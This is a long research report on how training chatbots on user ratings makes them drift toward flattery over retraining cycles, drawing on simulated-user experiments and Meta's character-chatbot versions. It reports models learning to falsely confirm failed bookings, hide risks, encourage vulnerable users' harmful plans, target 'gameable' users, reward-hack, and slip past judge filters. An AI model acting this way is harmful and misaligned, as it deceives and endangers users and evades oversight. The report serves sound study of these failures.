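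The team generally found that heart and helpfulness scores rose together, so users did not necessarily prefer the less helpful answers. They suggest that putting more training effort into hearts left less for helpfulness. They propose rewarding hearts only when a response already scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

The three versions allow a rough check on the odds formula. If training had reached the exact optimum for a single combined reward, tripling the weight on hearts would have tripled the effect on the log-odds of saying "bye." Compared with the version without hearts, the log-odds rose by about 1.0 at a weight of 0.1 and 1.4 at a weight of 0.3, a much smaller difference than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the team optimized helpfulness, safety and hearts on separate sets of prompts, so it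 never added the three scores into the single sum that the formula assumes.

One round was enough to produce a measurable shift toward approval, and at a weight of 0.3 it came with reward hacking and a clear loss in the helpfulness score. But the experiment measured tone and conversational habits, not agreement with false claims. Because the reward model for hearts was a poor judge of facts, its scores give little indication of whether the versions trained on hearts became less truthful. The team also did not train any of the three versions for a second round with the same weights, so the experiment does not show whether the effect grows.

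### When a second round adds to the first

The effect of a second round depends on its reference model. Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot trains again with the same reward and the same β. If it keeps the original model as the reference, the second round has the same optimum as the first, and the share of flattering answers stays at 15.5 percent. If it uses the newly trained model as the reference, the second round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by another 1.65.

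| Rounds completed | Original model stays the reference | Latest model becomes the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 23% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 45% |

With a moving reference, the share of flattering answers rises faster each round, from about 5 percentage points per round to about 12, even though the reward has not changed. The rise slows only once more than half of all answers are flattering. A company that extrapolated from its first round would therefore underestimate the increase over the next few.

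Shu and colleagues prove that *K* such rounds give the same policy as a single round from the original model with the penalty reduced to β/*K*. Four rounds in the example are equivalent to one round with a quarter of the penalty. The number of rounds needed to go from a starting share to a target share is

*K* = (β/reward gap) × log(target odds/starting odds).

If the gap is 0.5β, going from 10 to 50 percent takes 4.4 rounds, so five in practice. It takes 22 rounds if the gap is 0.1β, and two if the gap is 2β. So no single number of rounds can hold for all companies, even in this simplified setting.

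Researchers disagree about which model to use as the reference. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original model throughout. They note that a similar method that replaces the reference after each iteration resembles algorithms that maximize the reward with no penalty. This is because β/*K* in the formula shrinks toward zero as rounds accumulate. With that method, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total.

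Developers have a practical reason to move the reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs for reasoning, reports that the KL term can dominate as training continues, which makes the updates progressively smaller. Periodically resetting the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy lets the model keep improving, but it also lets flattery keep growing if the reward favors it. These resets happen during a training run, so one update cycle may contain several rounds in the sense used here.

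The calculation also assumes that the reward gap stays the same, but users may tire of flattery as it becomes more obvious. Once the reward stops favoring flattery, the share falls back to 10 percent if the reference is the original model, but stays at the level it has reached if the reference moves. With a moving reference, it falls only if users start to reward candor over flattery. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with noisy preference data, where any bias in one round's model becomes part of the next round's objective when that model becomes the reference.

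### What one cycle passes to the next

One training round can affect the next through the model's weights, text the model wrote, the preference data and reward models, and the company's choice of which candidate to release. Each can make the effects of ratings accumulate, but to different degrees.

A model's weights have the most direct influence on its behavior. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained them repeatedly with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favor chosen responses over rejected ones without a separate reward model. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This imitated users who always preferred the newer model, although the experiment had no real raters.

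When each cycle continued from the previous weights and used them as the reference, the trait often grew stronger, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per cycle, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle, as the formula predicts for a fixed reference.

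An automated grader rated the models in which the trait grew as fairly coherent, although in one of the more extreme runs sentences had become much shorter by the fourth cycle. A trait can therefore grow without an obvious breakdown that would alert developers. The study used small datasets and 12 questions per trait, and it did not include sycophancy in this part, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the speed.

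Restarting also discards useful improvements, and it only returns the model to its original level of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model deferred to false claims in the prompt. Base models largely lacked a second behavior, dropping a correct answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint showed it. Restarting from a pretrained base may therefore remove much of the second behavior, only for post-training to restore it.

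Text from the previous model influences training less when nobody selects it. In another part of their study, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned the original model in each cycle on unselected responses from the latest model. Traits usually persisted or faded, and one lasted at least 20 cycles without growing, but sycophancy grew in one run. When the team repeated that run with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts that reused the initial sycophantic model, and in none of those that trained that model again.

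A tendency to flatter could conceivably survive even if developers filter out every flattering response. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from number sequences written by a model with that trait. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for steady drift in a commercial chatbot.

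*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people choose among a model's outputs according to some reward, and developers keep retraining on the chosen outputs, the expected reward rises to its maximum. The effects of ratings can therefore accumulate through the training data even if no round uses reinforcement learning or starts from the previous round's weights. This could happen at Meta's character team, which returns to an older Llama checkpoint but keeps its accumulated data.

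Mixing in data from another source limits the effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that, in theory, a retrained model reproduces the distribution of its training data, and a fairly small amount of high-quality real data keeps repeated retraining stable. But a stable model can still give flattering answers often. Suppose user selection multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.65 in each cycle, as in the example, and the company adds fixed reference data in which 10 percent of answers are flattering. Flattery levels off at about 19 percent if the reference data makes up half of each training set, and at about 78 percent if it makes up a tenth.

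Users' tastes may also change with exposure to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which the model and users' preferences influence each other. When all the training data comes from users' selections, whichever option has an initial advantage eventually takes over, so an early lead for a flattering style could become permanent. With enough reference data, the loop instead settles at the same outcome wherever it starts.

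Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training on a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses and trained a new, smaller reward model to guide the next policy. The best results came from training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarting the policy from the same fine-tuned model each round. Over the rounds, the responses that the small reward models scored highly came closer to those the larger model preferred, though the gains shrank after the third round.

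Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did worse. They started each round further from the original model, and after exploiting errors in the reward model in the first two rounds, they did not recover in the third or fourth. New preference data could correct the reward model, but the policy had lost much of the variety in its responses that it needed to recover.

This result is only partly reassuring for companies that train on user ratings. The simulated raters' preferences were correct by definition, so predicting them more accurately always made the reward model better. If real users prefer flattery, collecting more of their ratings will make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately. Keeping old data also keeps old preferences in the reward after users have changed their minds.

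Choosing releases by rating can change a model over many cycles even if ratings aren't used in training. How fast flattery accumulates this way depends on how much the candidates differ, how reliably the test identifies the more flattering ones, and whether the next round reuses the winner's weights, data or instructions.

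## Experiments that retrain a model repeatedly on simulated users

To count how many cycles ratings take to change a model, researchers need to repeatedly collect ratings and retrain the model while holding everything else fixed. Doing this with real people would be expensive and would expose them to a chatbot that the researchers expect to get worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to simulate the users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

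### One iteration, step by step

The training method is an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Bradley-Terry training needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, but KTO needs only single responses with a good or bad label, which is how companies receive thumbs. It makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely, relative to a reference model. Each iteration has four steps:

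1. The current model talks with simulated users. Every conversation starts from a different situation, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
2. Another language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rating model gives each one.
3. The researchers label the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
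4. They train the model for one pass over the labeled conversations. The result starts the next iteration.

Williams and colleagues ranked conversations because the rating models were bad at following instructions to give thumbs ratings only occasionally. Ranking keeps pushing the model to change, since some conversations always land in the top sixteenth, however small the differences between them. With real users that push can fade, because they can stop giving ratings.

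Each iteration starts from the previous one's weights, so changes can accumulate. The loop resembles a company's update cycle but omits the safety tests and release decision. The researchers trained until the ratings leveled off, then kept the checkpoint with the highest average rating, as they expected a company would.

### What the model learned in four settings

In therapy talk, simulated users describe a problem such as gambling, theft or violence, say they want to give in to it, and rate encouragement highly. During training, the model stopped mentioning the consequences and began to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction proposed selling medication from work, the trained model called the plan clever and helped with it.

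In the booking setting, the assistant tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate a reply poorly if it mentions the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Concealing bad news in this way is one form of the approval-favoring tendency. It doesn't depend on unusual users, because almost anyone would be pleased by a false confirmation until they found out. The setup did make the lie easier for the model to discover, because the assistant was told that users would not know about an error unless it told them.

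In the third setting, users seek advice on whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. A separate model estimates whether they go ahead. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which raises their later ratings. The model being trained learned to leave out the risks, and users took the risky action much more often.

In the political setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users asked leading questions. Llama already agreed with them a good deal before training, but afterward it endorsed even extreme views. It told one user who asked about force in politics that violence was "absolutely necessary."

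The learned behavior also carried over to topics the model had not trained on, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained on advice consistently lied about bookings too.

### What "a few iterations" amounts to

Williams and colleagues write that harmful behaviors appear "within just a few iterations" and become more extreme as training continues. They plot the curves but don't state in the text at which iteration each behavior appears. Other details of the experiment give a rough idea of how much training is involved.

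Most runs sample 160 starting situations per environment in each iteration. The researchers divide each setting into smaller environments, such as the 12 topics in therapy talk. If the figure of 160 applies to each of these, an iteration looks like this:

| Setting | Environments | Conversations | Labeled conversations | Optimizer steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk, one type of user | 12 | 1,920 | 240 | 15 |
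| Booking | 4 | 640 | 80 | 10 |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 1,280 | 160 | 20 |
| Politics | 4 | 640 | 80 | 5 |

The step counts follow from a batch size of 16, with up to two replies per conversation in the booking and advice settings. The researchers' summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, mentions thousands of conversations per iteration, which fits this reading better than it fits a total of 160.

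Each environment has 3,200 starting situations, and no run uses the same one twice. Each iteration uses 160, so no run can last more than 20 iterations. "A few" iterations therefore means a few out of at most 20.

The shift takes very few optimizer steps. After five iterations, the therapy model has trained for about 75 steps and the politics model for about 25. Meta's single round of training on hearts took about 10,000 steps, each with eight times as many examples.

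Five retraining cycles take about a year at OpenAI's early pace and about a day at Cursor's. But one cycle at a large company can include far more training than all 20 simulated iterations, so a shift that took several iterations in simulation could happen within a single commercial update.

The learning rate also affects the shape of the curves. It starts at 0.00002 and falls by 10 percent after each iteration, so the first five of 20 iterations account for almost half of the total learning rate. Some of the early rise and later leveling off may therefore come from the schedule.

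The experiment needed few ratings. If users rated 0.6 percent of messages, as on Cider Chat, a service with a million messages a day would collect 240 ratings in about an hour, from about 40,000 messages. But in a real product those ratings would cover topics as varied as code, recipes and homework, while in the experiment they all concern one kind of conversation and favor the same behavior. The result is best read as a measure of how fast a model can shift when nearly every rating favors the same behavior.

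The training method also affects how quickly behavior changes. In early runs, the team used a variant of expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model only on the best conversations. The model developed similar behavior, but more slowly and less reliably, which suggests that also training on thumbs-down ratings speeds up the change.

The researchers also trained Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They conclude that harmful strategies emerge in a variety of safety-trained models, but they don't say whether larger models shift sooner.

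### When only 2 percent of users reward harm

In the therapy runs described so far, every user rewards encouragement. Williams and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many people would prefer to hear a difficult truth. They mixed "gameable" users, who reward the chatbot for endorsing harmful behavior, with users who reward appropriate advice. The chatbot could see notes from earlier sessions, which described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced, and the others as independent.

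Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still treating the rest appropriately. One example compares two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, one independent and one gullible. The model helped the independent owner look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

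In these runs, unlike the others, the same training steps produced both kinds of behavior. The harm to gameable users therefore came from how those users rated responses, not from retraining many times.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. The researchers suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more than the percentage. If 2 percent of users are gameable, an iteration with 2,000 conversations includes 40 with gameable users. Ranking could also increase their influence. If the researchers rank all users together and the gameable ones give the highest ratings, those 40 conversations would supply about a third of the 125 thumbs-up examples.

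Such a shift would barely change the average. If every reply to the 2 percent became harmful and nothing else changed, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by 2 percentage points.

Targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. In the revised version of the study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one run, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users faster than it did with notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible makes the model more careful at first. With no notes and only subtle differences in the opening message, the model struggled to separate the groups in a single reply but did better with two replies.

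When the opening messages were identical, the model could identify gameable users only from what they wrote next. It still learned the harmful behavior, but because these cues were weak, it often misclassified users. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 percent of conversations with other users, who never rewarded the behavior.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines a related problem in chatbots trained for empathy. In theory, preference learning optimizes for an average over user types if the model can't see which type it is talking to. The study trains a model on the satisfaction of a mixed population, in which some users are at fault in the situation they describe and others are not. It tests whether the model becomes worse at telling the two groups apart or more willing to endorse anyone, and the paper's title indicates the second.

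### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to every iteration. The data came from two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. It had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples.

This result probably differs from the earlier calculation, in which fixed reference data limited the growth of flattery, because the calculation assumed reference answers to the same kinds of prompts. General safety data contains few conversations like the simulated therapy sessions, so a model can probably learn from both without much conflict.

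The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried several versions:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful
- a long list of principles to check it against
- a five-point harm scale, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general question again, but with vetoed conversations used as thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't help. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, when the ticket search failed for someone interested in a film festival, it said that reading subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. The judge missed much of this, even though it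 could see the error message and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix and the next form of manipulation may be harder to detect.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. One possible explanation, given in their summary, is that slightly more indulgent replies kept getting better ratings among those mild enough to pass, and the model may have extrapolated from that pattern. If so, a company can't make its ratings safe just by deleting the worst examples. The odds formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each response's reward separately, whereas changing the weights to favor one response can also make similar, more extreme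 responses more likely.

### What the standard tests registered

The team also gave the trained models three public tests. The first measures how much accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third measures the probability that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

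| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Quiz results worsened in two of the runs where all users were gameable. Before training, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 15 points after therapy training and by 17 after political training. But the model that lied about bookings scored the same as before, and the one that learned to hide risks appeared to have improved. Training with 2 percent gameable users barely changed the results, presumably because the quiz questions included none of the notes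 that trigger the behavior. The model trained with safety data scored better than the original model on all three tests but remained harmful in therapy conversations, so a company relying on these tests would have concluded that the model had improved.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning sign either. The researchers asked trained models to think in a scratchpad before answering, which the models had never done in training. The models occasionally described exploiting a vulnerable user but usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the person.

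### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

The simulated users rate responses according to the researchers' instructions. In the overspending topic, the researchers told the rating model that a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the odds formula, this creates a large, steady reward gap, so few rounds are needed. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky actions to consistently turn out well.

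They reply that the argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, because the model can find them. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. The Claude thumbs data described earlier also supports the premise, since conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions received more approval than average.

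The experiment is good evidence that such a shift can happen, but much weaker evidence of how quickly. Gameable users accounted for 2 percent of its therapy conversations, not of all traffic. Suppose one message in 50 belongs to a therapy conversation, 2 percent of those come from gameable users, and users rate 0.6 percent of messages. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day would collect about 6,000 such ratings daily, while one with a million messages a day would collect two or three. If the effect depends on the absolute number of these ratings, models at the largest services could learn to target a minority within one cycle, while small services might take years to gather enough examples. Even at a large service, other training data could dilute the effect.

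Simulated users may also behave less like people as a conversation goes on. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that simulated users are already highly sycophantic toward the chatbot in their first response and grow more so, while real users become only slightly more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues' conversations contain at most two replies, which limits this problem but doesn't remove the difference at the start. *PRISM-X* measures what users write rather than how they rate, so it can't show whether simulated users give more generous ratings than real ones.

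### Later experiments

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses a similar KTO procedure but collects conversations and trains only once. It varies the share of biased users, then tests the model on a general benchmark for deception. A share of nearly 40 percent was enough to substantially reduce the honesty of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. This is consistent with the earlier result at 2 percent, because a general benchmark detects broad dishonesty and can miss harm that appears only with certain users. Together, the results suggest that a small group of users can quickly change how a model treats them, but that changing how it treats everyone takes many more biased ratings.

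*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports emergent misalignment in a different kind of task. Qwen and Llama models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and were then trained on simulated audiences' reactions. Training usually made the election messages and posts more successful but did little for Qwen's sales. The study compares harmful behavior in the original and trained models, so it measures how much that behavior changed but not how quickly.

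*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model can drift even without bad ratings. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on feedback from harmless simulated users, who praise qualities such as clarity and accept refusals without complaint. If so, a company would need the comparison series described earlier to distinguish this drift from the effect of biased ratings.

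These studies make it more plausible that the effect is general, but they don't establish that a current commercial model would shift in as few iterations as Llama 3 did. There is even less evidence from real users. Nie and colleagues kept predicted user reactions out of the reward for Meta's character chatbots, partly because an experiment with the version they call V12 failed.

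## Fifteen generations of Meta's character chatbots

Meta's character team released fifteen models between March 2024 and March 2025, and V12 was the twelfth. No company has publicly described a longer series of production checkpoints. Mainly staff and contractors tested the first seven, which came before Meta opened the product, AI Studio, to users in the United States on July 29, 2024 (Meta, 2024). The other eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025, 19 to 41 days apart and about a month on average. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit AI Studio characters, though existing ones remain active and are moving to newer models.

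### What happened in each cycle

After releasing a version, the team gathered conversations from live traffic and from an internal site where contractors, researchers and content specialists chatted with the characters. Paid annotators then either read a finished conversation and ranked alternatives for its last turn, or chatted with a character and ranked two responses at every turn. They also marked responses that refused a harmless request or repeated stock phrases. The team filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to judge by those features.

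Training had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 70B on safety data, some of Llama's own post-training data, and the responses that rejection sampling had selected. A small amount of direct preference optimization then fixed urgent safety and style problems. Finally, reinforcement learning raised the score from the annotators' reward model. Its KL penalty used a running average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference, so a preference could build up within a cycle. Restarting from Llama then removed that preference from the weights.

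Habits could still pass to the next version through the training data. Reinforcement learning used prompts from live conversations, in which earlier versions had written the characters' messages. At one point about 4 percent of responses contained "OMG." The next version trained on conversations in which a character had already written "OMG," and language models tend to continue in the style of earlier turns.

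Before release, each candidate went through standard benchmarks, about a dozen measures of tone and format, and a comparison by reward model. The result of that comparison is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the new version's response to the old one's. The A/B test then measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, averaged only over users who were active at all. For both, Nie and colleagues report

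lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1).

If control users chat on 2 days in 7, a breadth lift of 8.8 percent raises that to about 2.2 days. Neither breadth nor depth measures whether users got anything true or useful from the conversation. Depth can also mislead because a version that attracts occasional visitors may lower the average even if nobody chats less.

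### Engagement from version to version

Before launch, annotators compared each version with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every version narrowly beat its predecessor, with win rates between 50.2 and 52.5 percent. Against GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 38.5 percent for V2 to 46.2 percent for V7.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of successive comparisons add up, so the five narrow wins from V3 to V7 imply that annotators would prefer V7 to V2 about 56 percent of the time. The comparisons with GPT-4o imply a similar figure, about 58 percent. The gains therefore accumulated, even though each version's win rate over the previous one was close to 50 percent. An unwanted trait could grow in the same way, and a team that only compared neighboring versions might miss it.

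After launch, the evidence came from A/B tests on live traffic:

| Version | Release | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 19, 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sep 11 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sep 30 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | Oct 25 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov 25 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
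| V13 | Jan 5, 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | Feb 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar 25 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to the figures in Nie and colleagues' paper, though they write that seven did. Each measure rose in seven versions, but the exceptions differ (V8 and V12). Both gains were statistically significant in four of the six versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14).

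Some of the gains came from new features. V9 could draw pictures on request, and the team credits this feature with a 1.7 percent lift in breadth, which is V9's whole gain. V10 could also send pictures unprompted, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that version. The lifts therefore don't measure how much the characters' conversation changed.

If each version's control group used the version before it, multiplying the lifts gives a total gain of about 21 percent in breadth and 74 percent in depth. Multiplying gains this way tends to overstate the total. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight cycles on Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developers changed its standing instructions but not the model's weights. In each cycle they tested up to three new sets of instructions on real users for about 48 hours, then adopted the one that most increased the share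 of users returning the next day. Seven cycles produced a winner, and multiplying the winners' gains gives 29.4 percent. The winner of a noisy test has often been lucky, however, and after correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2 percent.

The same bias affects Meta's total to the extent that the team chose versions by their test results. The correction would probably be smaller than for Ash, because only two of Ash's eight cycles were convincing on their own, while lifts like V11's 18.2 percent are several times their margin of error. Nie and colleagues also caution that model updates don't account for all of the product's growth in engagement.

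### When the tone changed

A language model judged the sentiment of responses to a set of internal prompts. The share judged positive is the closest thing in the series to a measure of approval-seeking.

| Version | Days since V1 | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | 47.3% |
| V2 | 17 | 47.3% |
| V3 | 43 | 47.4% |
| V4 | 78 | 49.7% |
| V5 | 98 | 54.1% |
| V6 | 121 | 55.1% |
| V7 | 133 | 55.6% |
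| V8 | 161 | 63.0% |

The share didn't change in the first two cycles. It rose about 2 points in the third, and by the fourth it was almost 7 points above where it started. Nie and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. If there were 1,000, a difference of up to about 4 points could be due to chance, so the rise would first be clear at V5, after four cycles and 14 weeks.

Nie and colleagues describe the increase, from roughly 45 to 60 percent, as a change from V1 to V15. But the published sentiment values stop at V8, three weeks after launch, and leave out the seven later versions, which real users had the most chance to influence.

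More than half of the rise came before the launch, so public ratings can't explain most of it. A more likely cause is the annotators, whose job was to pick the more engaging response. The largest single increase came with V8, when live traffic may have started to contribute, yet V8 brought no clear gain in engagement. Other parts of the training also changed. Between V2 and V3, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 72 to 80 percent, and a change in conversational style can't easily explain that.

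Training a model to be warm can make it sycophantic, though a cheerful response isn't necessarily so. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They took real chatbot conversations, had the responses rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on them. Across questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same conversations, and these stayed about as accurate as before or improved.

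The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model scored lower on MMLU. From V3 to V14, Meta's models rose from 80 to 85 percent on MMLU and from 87 to 94 percent on GSM8K. These gains don't rule out that the characters also became more likely to agree with false claims, because the test questions don't include a user's opinion. It is unclear how large such an effect might be at Meta, since Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth directly and Meta's team didn't.

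### How V12 failed

By the reward model's scores on user traffic, V12 had the highest win rate of any version, beating its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons. On internal traffic it won only 43.7 percent, the lowest rate in the series. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by a statistically significant 2.9 percent.

This is reward hacking in a deployed product. Nie and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, with reinforcement learning pushing the policy toward kinds of responses that were too rare in the reward model's training data to be scored reliably. They then adopted a rule to keep win rates below 65 percent, and ideally around 60.

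The rule doesn't fit the results very well. The team says V13 to V15 followed it, but V14 exceeded the limit, winning 68.1 percent on user traffic, and had the largest breadth lift of any version. V11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12, which failed, and at most 11 for any other version. But with only one failure as evidence, either rule could be wrong.

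User reactions may have contributed to V12's failure. The team gives that failure as one reason for keeping predicted reactions out of the reward, so V12's reward may have included them, but Nie and colleagues never say so. If it did, one cycle of training directly on predicted reactions was enough to make the product slightly less engaging. If it didn't, the annotators' preferences caused the same problem without user reactions in the reward.

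The recovery was quick. V13 came 41 days later and raised depth by 19.4 percent. Even if its control group was using V12, recovering V12's loss would account for only about 3 points of that gain. Starting again from Llama, rather than from V12's weights, probably helped. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, policies that kept their weights after exploiting the reward model did not recover.

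The A/B test caught V12 because its users chatted less. It would not have caught a version that flattered people and kept them talking.

### Emojis that earned no reward

Nie and colleagues also say that V12 overused emojis. They report a 238.5 percent change in the share of responses with emojis, which spiked at V11 and V12, and say that new annotation guidelines and a different data mix brought the share back down.

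The paper's results by version confirm neither the surge in emojis nor its correction. Emojis appeared in 27.8 percent of V1's responses, 10.3 percent of V9's, 15.9 percent of V11's and 16.7 percent of V12's, and there are no later values. The figure of 238.5 percent matches the increase in a different measure, the share of responses containing a list, which rose from 3.9 percent in V2 to a peak of 13.2 percent in V15, the last version. The paper may have mixed up the two measures. V12 could still have put more emojis into each response, or used more of them with real users, because the emoji measure only counts whether a response to an internal prompt contains any.

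A separate experiment gives better evidence of how a habit like this spreads. The team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The team says the policy copied emojis from earlier turns in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result suggests another explanation. If responses with emojis also tend to have the cheerful wording that the reward model scores highly, training would make both more common, even though the reward model is given only the words. The team would have needed a second run on prompts without emojis to separate the two explanations, and it doesn't report one.

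Whatever the cause, the habit more than doubled in about a hundredth as many steps as Meta's single round of training on hearts.

Style preferences are also hard to keep out of the reward model itself, because a few examples can create one. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers mixed examples favoring lists into a reward model's training data. These examples made up 0.7 percent of the data, but they raised the rate at which the model preferred a response with a list from 51 to 77.5 percent. Removing every example of a pattern from the data didn't fully remove the bias either. At Meta, each reward model trained on all the earlier comparisons, so a small skewed batch could have influenced every later version.

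In addition to cleaning its reward model, the team started using a program to remove stock phrases and repair broken formatting in the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement-learning prompts. This cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60 percent.

### Whether the loop corrects itself

Nie and colleagues conclude from episodes like these that a version may get worse in some respect, but the next few versions correct it. Several measures support this conclusion. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9 percent in V4 to 22.2 percent in V5, then fell to 5.8 percent by V8. Long, unformatted blocks of text fell from 12.2 percent of responses in V5 to 0.9 percent in V14, despite a rise in V13. On a difficult set of Hindi conversations, the share of responses in the wrong language dropped from 75 to 1.5 percent after the team collected examples of the problem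 and trained on them.

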